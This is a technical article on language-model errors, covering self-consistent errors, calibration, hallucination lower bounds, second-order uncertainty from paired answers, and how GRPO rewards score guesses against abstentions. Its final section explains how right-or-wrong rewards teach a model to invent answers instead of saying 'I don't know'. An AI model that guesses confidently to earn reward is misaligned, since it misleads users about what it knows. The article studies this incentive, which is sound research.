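### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school-science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

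A detector that treats consistency as a sign of knowledge therefore misses self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by the chance that they rate a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The second score is low almost by definition, because self-consistent errors show no disagreement, while some right answers show a little and so look more suspect.

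Some of these errors may be failures of recall, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes unlikely answers even rarer and can keep a right answer that the model has stored from appearing. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right one 20%, that temperature raises the wrong answer's probability to 94%. The chance that all 15 samples are wrong is then about 40% (0.94¹⁵).

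Tan and colleagues suggest that some self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, come from common misconceptions in the training text, but they did not test this. If so, different models should share many of these errors. Yet when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Checking answers against a second model can therefore often reveal errors that resampling the first would miss.

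### Does longer reasoning make errors less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, split errors into a consistent and an inconsistent part. The split works as follows for a question with four options. Write each answer as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and average them over many tries. The consistent part, *bias²*, is the squared distance between this average and the right answer. The inconsistent part, *variance*, is the average squared distance between the single tries and their average. The two add up to the total error:

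error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error the *error-incoherence*. Three imaginary models show how it behaves.

| Behaviour on a four-option question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Guesses evenly among the options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |

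The model that slips has the highest incoherence, but the one that knows nothing still scores 50%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" gets confused with the everyday one.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. Bias and variance were both larger on science questions that led to longer reasoning, and variance grew faster. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but much less consistent.

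That comparison does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The questions would then produce the pattern in any model. A model may also reason for longer on the tries where it has already gone wrong.

When Hägele and colleagues deliberately raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging *E* answers had a much clearer effect, reducing variance to about 1/*E* of its single-answer value and leaving bias unchanged, as the theory predicts.

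Althoubi instead switched reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of agreement rose from 30% to 49%. The pattern held when Althoubi counted only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

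This result and that of Hägele and colleagues seem to conflict, but both could be true because the studies made different comparisons. Althoubi looked only at wrong answers and compared some reasoning with none, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. A normal amount of reasoning may remove many slips, while unusually long reasoning may be a sign that the model is struggling on that attempt.

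Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model got right on fewer than half of its eight tries, from 37% to 14%. On such problems, a vote over the answers may pick a wrong one. On the mathematics set, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

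## Does next-word prediction treat the two kinds of error differently?

In pretraining, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and doesn't mark answers right or wrong. If that probability was 25%, the loss is the same whether the model lacks a fact or has made a mistake on a task it can usually do. A difference between the two cases appears only when training combines the effects of many examples.

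### The gradient from one example

A language model first computes a score *z* for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*:

*p* = exp(*z*) / Σ exp(*z*), where the sum runs over all the options

The cross-entropy loss is then

*L* = −ln *p*(right) = −*z*(right) + ln Σ exp(*z*)

The last term contributes *p* to the gradient for each option's score, and −*z*(right) contributes −1 for the right option only. The gradient is therefore *p* − 1 for the right option and *p* for each of the others. Training raises scores with a negative gradient and lowers those with a positive one.

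Suppose the text says that a person was born in autumn. The model has no information about this person, so it gives each season 25%. The gradient is −0.75 for autumn and +0.25 for each of the other three seasons. Elsewhere the text says that the word LADDER has two Ds. The model usually counts letters well, but on this word it gives 25% each to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gradient is again −0.75 for "2" and +0.25 for each of the other three numbers.

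The values match because the formula depends only on the probabilities. A step of size 1 on the scores would raise the right option from 25% to about 48% in both cases.

The gradient shrinks as the model improves. If the right option has a probability of 95%, its gradient is −0.05, a fifteenth of the value at 25%. Pretraining therefore corrects the remaining errors more and more slowly on a task that the model nearly always gets right.

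### What many examples add up to

A model computes its scores from parameters that many examples share, so training on one example also changes the scores for others. The lasting effect of an example therefore depends on how the others change the same parameters.

A simplified model with one adjustable weight shows the difference. The weight is added to the score of whichever option a rule picks. While every option is still at 25%, the weight's gradient is −0.75 when the rule picks the right option and +0.25 when it picks a wrong one. For letter-counting, the rule could be to go through the word and count. For seasons of birth, the rule has to use something like the person's name, and any such rule picks the right season for about one new person in four. The table shows these gradients for four examples of each kind.

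| Example | Weight for the season rule | Weight for the counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Total | 0 | −3 |

Example 1 gives the same gradient in both columns. Summed over all the examples, the season gradients cancel, so the model stays at 25% for each season, the best it can do for strangers. The counting gradients add up, so the weight grows until the right count has nearly all the probability and the error disappears.

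The uniform guess is also stable. Averaged over many people, the gradient for an option is *p* − *q*, where *q* is the share of people for whom that option is right. If the model's probability for autumn rose to 40%, the average gradient would be 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15, and training would lower the probability again. If more people were born in summer, the model's probabilities would settle at the real shares instead of at 25% each.

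The gradients cancel only for people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. When the text repeats one person's birthday, the gradients for parameters tied to that name all point the same way, so the model can store the fact.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this sequence in small models trained on biographies of invented people. Each person had six random attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, so no fact followed from any other. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was, which brought the loss down to the best level possible without information about individuals. The loss stayed there for a while before the models began to learn where each person was born. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, as one would expect if a model needs several exposures to the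 same person before it starts learning these facts.

Cancelling gradients only partly explain the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues found that the models were also developing the internal mechanism for looking up a name. Attention patterns determine which earlier words a model draws on, and when the researchers gave a new model the patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

The experiment also showed that real models depart from the ideal guess. As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. This may be because the facts are stored in shared parameters, so learning one person's birthplace can shift the prediction for an unseen person with a similar name.

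### Patterns the model cannot represent

Whether gradients cancel or add up depends on the model as well as on the fact. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The pattern is obvious to a reader, but the model sees only "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, the gradients cancel at 50% for each pronoun, and the model is wrong half the time, however much data it is trained on.

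Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's trouble with letters in the same class. Next-word prediction thus removes errors on a pattern to the extent that the model can represent and learn that pattern. Where it can't, the model spreads probability across several options, much as it does for an unknown birthday.

### Why low loss leads to calibration

The balance between predicted and actual shares also holds for groups of statements, and this is why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues show it with a rescaling argument. Take all the statements to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose that together they receive 80% of the model's probability but make up only 60% of the real text. Now multiply the probability of each of them by a factor *s* and rescale everything to add up to 1. The average loss changes by

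−0.6 ln *s* + ln(0.8*s* + 0.2)

At *s* = 1 the slope of this expression is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so reducing *s* lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at *s* = 0.375, where the group's share has fallen to 60% and the loss is about 0.10 lower than at *s* = 1.

In general, the slope is the model's share for the group minus the real share. Kalai and colleagues call the size of this gap δ. Unless δ is zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should have learned it during training.

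This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. It also requires no knowledge, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

### A lower bound on errors

One might expect a good predictor trained on error-free text to produce no errors. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In this task, half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. With |*V*| for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

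error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately:

- **It accepts a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging task. The model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much.
- **It rejects a true statement.** Suppose that rejected statements make up a certain share of the real text. By calibration, the model also writes rejected statements about that often, give or take δ. Valid ones can absorb at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this probability, because there are |*V*| of them with at most 1/|*E*| each. The rest falls on false statements.

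The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. There are 364 false dates and one true one, and a model without information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on the half of the task where the date is true. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

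### Facts that appear once

Turning this into an overall error rate requires knowing how often a question concerns a fact that the training text doesn't contain. A method going back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. If one training example is removed at random and treated as new text, its fact is missing from the rest only if it appeared nowhere else. The share of examples whose fact appears once therefore estimates the chance that the next example contains an unseen fact.

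Suppose the text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each, in obituaries. The *singleton rate* is 2/10, or 20%, because two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once. The rate is a share of all mentions, not of the four distinct birthdays, half of which are singletons.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to bound the errors of language models. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and abstentions. With *N* training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

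error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound for birthdays approaches 20% as *N* grows, if δ is zero. At 100 million examples it is 18%, and at a million it is about 8%. At ten thousand it falls below zero and gives no information.

Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly on the rest. All of its errors concern unseen facts, and its error rate nearly matches the lower bound, so the result does not imply that models get once-seen facts wrong. Real models do worse on the facts they have seen, since they fail to store some and fail to recall others.

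### What the theorem assumes

The singleton result assumes a simplified world. Each question has one right answer, which is drawn at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. The training text contains no errors. Questions are asked with the same frequencies as in the training text, so the 20% doesn't apply directly to what users ask. False training text or several wordings for the same fact would probably add errors, in which case the bound would still hold.

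The independence assumption matters more. Many real facts are partly predictable, as when a surname gives a clue to a birthplace. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that Kalai and Vempala's version treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. They add a group of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will average one discovery for each falsehood. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and the models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more correct new predictions. This fits the theory because the singleton rate measures how much probability falls on unseen statements, some of which can be true.

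The theorem also explains little about slips. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic, yet models do make such errors. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though published work tends to be mentioned several times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor models could be to blame. The theorem's bound is a minimum, and errors of this kind come on top of it.

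In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship on film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They trained simple bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, and varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from 0% to 50%.

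By the theorem, a calibrated model trained only on facts it saw once should have been wrong nearly all the time. The lower figure is possible because these models were not calibrated, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration grew with the singleton rate. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, which reduced false statements by up to 40%. In language models they trained further on biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups.

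### A model that abstains escapes the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for *base models*, meaning models that have only been pretrained. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise abstains would also avoid errors, but it would not be calibrated in the sense of δ, because it would no longer match the distribution of the text.

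Adding abstentions to the pretraining text doesn't solve the problem. If half of the examples for a type of question are answered "I don't know", a calibrated model will abstain half the time on unseen questions of that type and guess the rest of the time. People who write "I don't know" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which may not match the model's. Developers can change this behaviour in post-training, although reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

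### From words to meanings

All this concerns the probabilities of particular texts, but users care about what an answer means. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning, and the loss doesn't group them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are still calibrated on meanings. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those that meant the same, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model was *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matched how often the largest group was right. For example, the largest group would be right on 70% of the questions where it held 70% of the answers.

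Their explanation extends the rescaling argument. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a set, but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every wording of those meanings less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn.

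This adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at "Paris". It writes one token at a time, so to make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. Base models should therefore be calibrated when they answer directly, but may not be when they reason first, because the answer then depends on reasoning they haven't done yet.

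More than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely supported this. The questions came from two trivia and two mathematics collections. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, so a small model can be wrong far more often than a large one without being worse calibrated.

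Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering mathematics questions. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples, so the models were unexpectedly underconfident. One would expect this pattern from slips, because individual attempts go wrong in different ways while the right answer recurs.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. For five Qwen2.5 models and three styles of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted the spread well.

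Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theory. They lack full proofs for two of its three steps, including the claim that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments. The theory covers only the model's confidence in its top answer, measured by repeated sampling. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because the theory also requires questions similar to the training data.

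### The same 80% for different errors

Calibrated confidence is reliable on average, but users can't tell from it what to do about a doubtful answer. For example, a model might report 80% confidence on every question in two hypothetical sets of 100 questions each. The first set covers facts the model half knows. It always gives the same answer to a given question, and 80 of its 100 answers are right. The second set contains tasks on which the model makes careless mistakes, and it gets each question right in 80% of independent tries. The model is perfectly calibrated on both sets, with an expected Brier score of 0.16 on each.

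| Number right out of 100 | Half-known facts | Slips |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80 | 80 |
| Majority of five tries | 80 | about 94 |
| Looking the answer up | about 100 | 80, if there is nothing to look up |

Retrying helps only with the slips and looking up only with the half-known facts, but the reported confidence is the same for both.

Asking the model again may not distinguish the two kinds of error either, because a model that samples its answers at random can also vary on facts it half knows. Suppose it gives one date 80% of the time and another 20%. Two answers will then disagree 32% of the time, the same as for a model that gives the right count 80% of the time and a single wrong count otherwise. Voting will usually pick the more probable answer in both cases. The more probable count is right, but a calibrated model's more probable date is still wrong in one such case out of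 five.

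## Can any loss function make a model report ignorance separately from chance?

Every coin in one box is fair. In a second box, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, but they all look alike. Someone tosses a coin from one of the boxes. The best forecast is 50% heads for either box. The uncertainty is chance if the coin came from the first box, since no study of the coin would reduce it, but ignorance if it came from the second, since one test toss would remove it.

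A model that sees only one toss per coin cannot learn to distinguish the two boxes. Both produce heads half the time, and the cross-entropy loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, is lowest at 50% for both. The difference shows up when the model sees two tosses per coin. The two results match half the time for the fair coins in the first box and every time for the coins in the second. Ten fair coins in a row would all give matching pairs only about once in a thousand attempts.

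### Distributions over probabilities

A model has to output more than "50%" to express the difference. It can give a *second-order prediction*, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. This distribution should put all its weight on 50% for the first box, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the second. Both distributions average 50%, and the spread around that average shows the model's ignorance.

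Several research groups have tried to train models to make such predictions from single outcomes. A common method takes an ordinary loss and averages it over the predicted distribution. With the Brier score, this gives

average loss = (*m* − *y*)² + variance

where *m* is the mean of the predicted distribution and *y* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The variance term penalises any admission of ignorance. For the second box, the honest prediction has a loss of 0.5, while the false claim that every coin is fair has a loss of only 0.25. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that a model trained this way will always claim complete certainty, however little data it has. After three heads in four tosses, it would be sure that the coin's chance of heads is exactly 75%.

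Some methods counter this with a second penalty, which pulls the prediction towards an even spread over all probabilities. The developer has to choose the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread of the best prediction in bits, from 0 for a single value to 9.97 for an even spread. The spread was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1, and 9.96 with a weight of 10. The figures were nearly the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. At the larger weights, the spread shrank as the number of tosses grew, as it should, but the developer cannot tell from the tosses which weight is right.

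### Why single outcomes are not enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any other loss could do better. The core of the answer follows from their definition of expected loss. Suppose a model's real belief is a distribution with mean *m*, and it reports some distribution *R*, honest or not. By its own belief, the loss it should expect is

*m* × loss(*R*, heads) + (1 − *m*) × loss(*R*, tails)

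The belief enters this formula only through *m*, which is 0.5 for both boxes, so any given report has the same expected loss for either box. The same report is therefore best for both, and no loss can make the honest report the single best choice in each case. In other words, no strictly proper scoring rule exists for second-order predictions.

This argument holds for any loss that compares a report with one outcome per case, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help. It doesn't apply if the loss can use a second outcome for the same case.

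The published theorem goes further and excludes even merely proper rules for two broad classes of losses. A rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. The theorem is too strong for one of these classes, because the ordinary Brier score of the mean *m* meets its conditions and is proper. An honest report gets the best expected score, but so does every other report with the same mean, so a model has no incentive to reveal its ignorance. Bengs and colleagues' conclusion that there "seems to be" no strictly proper rule still stands.

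They trace the problem to what training can measure. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so training compares the model's prediction about probabilities with an outcome instead. They conclude that a model can learn to represent its ignorance only if it starts from a *prior*, an assumption, made before it sees any data, about which probabilities are plausible.

A prior helps only if it is roughly right. Someone who assumes that every coin in the second box has two identical sides will know a coin's bias after one toss, but someone who assumes that all coins are nearly fair will stay wrong for a long time. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) showed this with two standard methods, a Gaussian process and an ensemble of models. Given plenty of data on a pattern that did not fit their assumptions, both reported low uncertainty where their predictions were wrong.

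### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues change the data instead of the loss. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict both with the usual cross-entropy loss. When it predicts the second answer, it can see the first.

They compare this to cheating in an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer can improve a guess by looking at someone else's paper, while an expert gains nothing from it. In the same way, seeing one toss helps to predict the next only if the model doesn't already know the coin's bias. How much the forecast changes after a look at the first answer therefore measures ignorance:

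variance = P(heads) × [P(heads again after heads) − P(heads)]

The formula works because the chance of two heads is the average of *q*² over the coins, where *q* is a coin's true chance of heads. Subtracting the square of the average *q* leaves the variance of *q*. The table adds a third box, in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The table's last two columns split the total uncertainty of 0.25, measured by the Brier score, into chance and ignorance.

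| Coins in the box | Forecast for one toss | Forecast after seeing heads | Chance | Ignorance (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 80% heads, half 20% | 50% | 68% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half always heads, half always tails | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

Training on pairs of tosses penalizes a model for being wrongly certain that a coin is fair. If the model treats the always-heads and always-tails coins as fair, it gives each pair of results a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. A model that knows only that the two tosses will match gives two heads and two tails a probability of 50% each, for a loss of 0.69.

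The main theorem is that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is *second-order calibrated*. This means that, for each group of cases the model cannot tell apart, it correctly gives both the average of the true probabilities and how much they vary. This result doesn't conflict with that of Bengs and colleagues, because ignorance here is a measurable property of the cases a model lumps together, whereas they were asking about a private belief.

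The variance also limits how far off individual forecasts can be. If a model forecasts a 50% chance of heads for a group of coins whose true chances of heads have a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the coins have a true chance between 40% and 60%.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model predicted what share of people would choose each label, so disagreement between people counted as chance. The better of two pair-trained models had an average reported variance of 0.054 and a squared error of 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary models named the objects equally accurately, but its reported variance was 0.014 and its squared error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra labels, the pair-trained model's reported variance rose to 0.153 and its error to 0.150. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148, but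 its reported variance stayed at 0.014.

The two answers have to be independent. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numerical measurements and proves that copying a single answer into both places makes the model report its total uncertainty as ignorance. With copied tosses, every pair from the box of fair coins would match, so the box would look just like the one with always-heads and always-tails coins.

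### More than two answers per case

Pairs give the average and the variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. Suppose that in a fourth box, 64% of the coins are fair, 18% always land heads and 18% always land tails. Its variance is 0.09, the same as for the box of 80% and 20% coins, and two tosses match 68% of the time in both. The two boxes also give the same probabilities for three tosses. With four tosses, all the results match 41% of the time for the 80% and 20% coins and 44% of the time for the mixed box.

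*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises the approach from two answers to any number *k*. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, across all the cases where it predicts a given distribution over probabilities, the true probabilities have that distribution. In the paper's example, a model predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell clear cases that need a cast from clear cases that don't. A second doctor's independent opinion on each image would distinguish these two possibilities.

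They prove that such a model's estimate of chance is right on average over the cases it treats alike, without assumptions about how the data are produced. With *k* answers per case, a model can learn the averages of *q*, *q*² and so on up to *q*ᵏ. Two answers per case are therefore enough to separate ignorance from chance when uncertainty is measured by the Brier score, which involves only *q* and *q*², but measures based on logarithms need more answers.

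Learning the full distribution can take a great deal of data. For questions with two possible answers, the error from having only *k* answers per case is at most 1/√*k* on a scale from 0 to 2, so 100 answers per case could still leave an error of 0.1. Suppose a developer also wants to estimate how sets of answers are distributed within one group of cases, to within 0.1 and with 95% probability. By the formula of Ahdritz and colleagues, about 1,000 cases are enough with two possible answers and two labels per case. With ten possible answers and ten labels per case, the guarantee requires nearly 13 million cases. Fewer may be enough in practice, but this growth makes the direct method unsuitable for free text.

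### Testing reported ignorance

Checking only the average and variance takes much less data. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, worked out how many pairs it takes to measure a model's second-order calibration error on yes-or-no questions. If the developer adds a little random noise to the model's outputs, the measurement error with *n* pairs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Without the noise, or some other smoothing or grouping of the outputs, the measurement error may never disappear, however many pairs the developer uses.

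The same method can correct a model after training. Ciosek and colleagues deliberately undertrained an ensemble on artificial data, so that its reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Correcting it with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74. They also tested the method on real votes by paid workers on the sentiment of messages about the weather. The task was to find messages on which two new workers would disagree. Their method found 46 disagreements per 100 messages checked, compared with 31 for the best method that corrected only the average. However, they had chosen the messages and built the scores so that the average alone would reveal little, so the gain is probably smaller in ordinary use.

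Testing with one outcome per case has the same limit as training with one. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of "epistemic calibration" that needs only one outcome per case. The test groups cases by predicted distribution and checks whether the share of positive outcomes in each group equals the distribution's mean. It can catch a model whose average is wrong at some levels of reported uncertainty. But a model that calls every coin in the second box fair would pass, because half the tosses land heads. A model that says each fair coin in the first box always lands on the same side would also pass.

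Simulated data avoids the problem, because the true probabilities are known. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate short memos about, for instance, a company that may default on its debts. Hidden factors also affect the outcome, but the program can still calculate the exact chance of default given the memo, such as 12.3%. The gap between a model's forecast and this figure is due to the model's ignorance, and the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

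They also found that when each case had only a few labels, a predictor could match the distribution of those labels closely and still be much further from the distribution of true probabilities. Much of this gap comes from treating the share of positive labels as the probability. For example, two tosses of a fair coin can come up 0%, 50% or 100% heads, although the chance of heads is always 50%. The variance formula avoids this error because it compares the two labels instead of averaging them.

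### Questions with one right answer

Most factual questions put to a language model resemble the second box. A person has one birthday, so the true probability of each date is either 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty is ignorance. Ten reliable registers would all give the same date, so a model trained on pairs of answers would learn to copy the first answer into the second place. If the model gives a date probability *p*, the variance is then *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on *p*.

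The impossibility result matters little when a developer knows that a question has one right answer, because ordinary calibrated confidence then already measures the model's ignorance. It matters for questions whose answers can vary, such as forecasts, matters of opinion and ambiguous requests. However, a second answer to these questions is not always available. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur only once per patient.

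Second answers can still help with factual questions when the model replies in free text, because one fact can be worded in many ways. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model (19 million parameters) on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were randomly chosen true statements about the digit, such as its spelling or the fact that it is even. A low probability for a particular sentence could mean that the model didn't know the digit, or only that it could have said many other true things.

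One method for separating ignorance from chance divides the probability of a sentence by its probability after the model has seen the same sentence as a first answer. If the model knows the fact being asked about, seeing the sentence first doesn't change its probability, and the ratio is 1. For a calibrated model, the chance that a sentence is false is at most 1 minus the ratio. This bound mostly held in the test, and filtering by the ratio removed false statements at least as well as filtering by probability or by agreement between samples. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed sentences had ratios of 10,000 or more.

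### Slips look like ignorance

Slips come from variation between the model's own attempts, not from chance or ignorance. Correct labels for a letter-counting question always agree, so chance cannot explain a slip on one. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) lists five sources of uncertainty about the true probabilities. They include randomness in training but not the random draws a model makes while it answers.

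Training on pairs would not separate slips from ignorance. Suppose a model gives the right count in 80% of attempts but always copies a count it has just seen. The variance formula gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16, the same as for a partly known fact that the model gives with 80% confidence. Johnson and colleagues' definition of a hallucination also covers both slips and ignorance, since it includes mathematical errors that the source of the training answers would not make.

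Training on pairs of answers to the same question could even make careless errors look like chance. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest training a smaller model on a large model's repeated answers. If the large model sometimes miscounts, its answers to the same question will differ, and the smaller model will learn that the count is a matter of chance.

A developer has to sample the model repeatedly to detect slips, as in the tests described earlier. The table compares three questions on which a model has 80% confidence, assuming that its slips are independent.

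| Question | Two correct labels agree | Majority of many samples is right |
|---|---|---|
| Toss of a coin known to land heads 80% of the time | 68% | 80% |
| Half-known fact | 100% | 80% |
| Task with slips | 100% | nearly 100% |

The first comparison requires two independent labels per question, and the second requires an answer key, so a user who has only the model's samples can't make either comparison.

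## What do right-or-wrong rewards teach about guessing?

Cross-entropy loss rewards accurate probabilities, whereas a right-or-wrong reward depends only on the answers the model samples. This reward gives a slip, a failed guess and "I don't know" a score of 0. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

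### Eight answers to one question

A widely used method of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It computes an *advantage* for each answer, which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write as

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a letter-counting question eight times and slips once. The average reward is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) = 0.331. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331 = +0.38, and the slip gets −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. Training changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, so it strongly discourages the slip.

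Suppose the question is a birthday that the model doesn't know. In eight answers, it guesses the right date once, names a wrong date four times, and says "I don't know" three times. The lucky guess gets +2.646, and the other seven answers, including the abstentions, get −0.378 each. In total, naming a date gains 2.646 − 4 × 0.378 = 1.13, and abstaining loses the same amount.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each other answer |
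|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Eight honest abstentions and eight invented dates therefore have the same effect. Training also can't correct an error the model repeats in every sample, like the self-consistent errors Tan and colleagues counted.

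The advantage depends on the success rate, not the cause of the error. If a model half knows a fact and answers correctly seven times out of eight, its one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the slip.

Rewarding a lucky guess about someone's birthday may teach the model that person's birthday. But that date doesn't help with other people's birthdays, so the only lesson that carries over is to name a date instead of abstaining.

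### Abstaining is never the best choice

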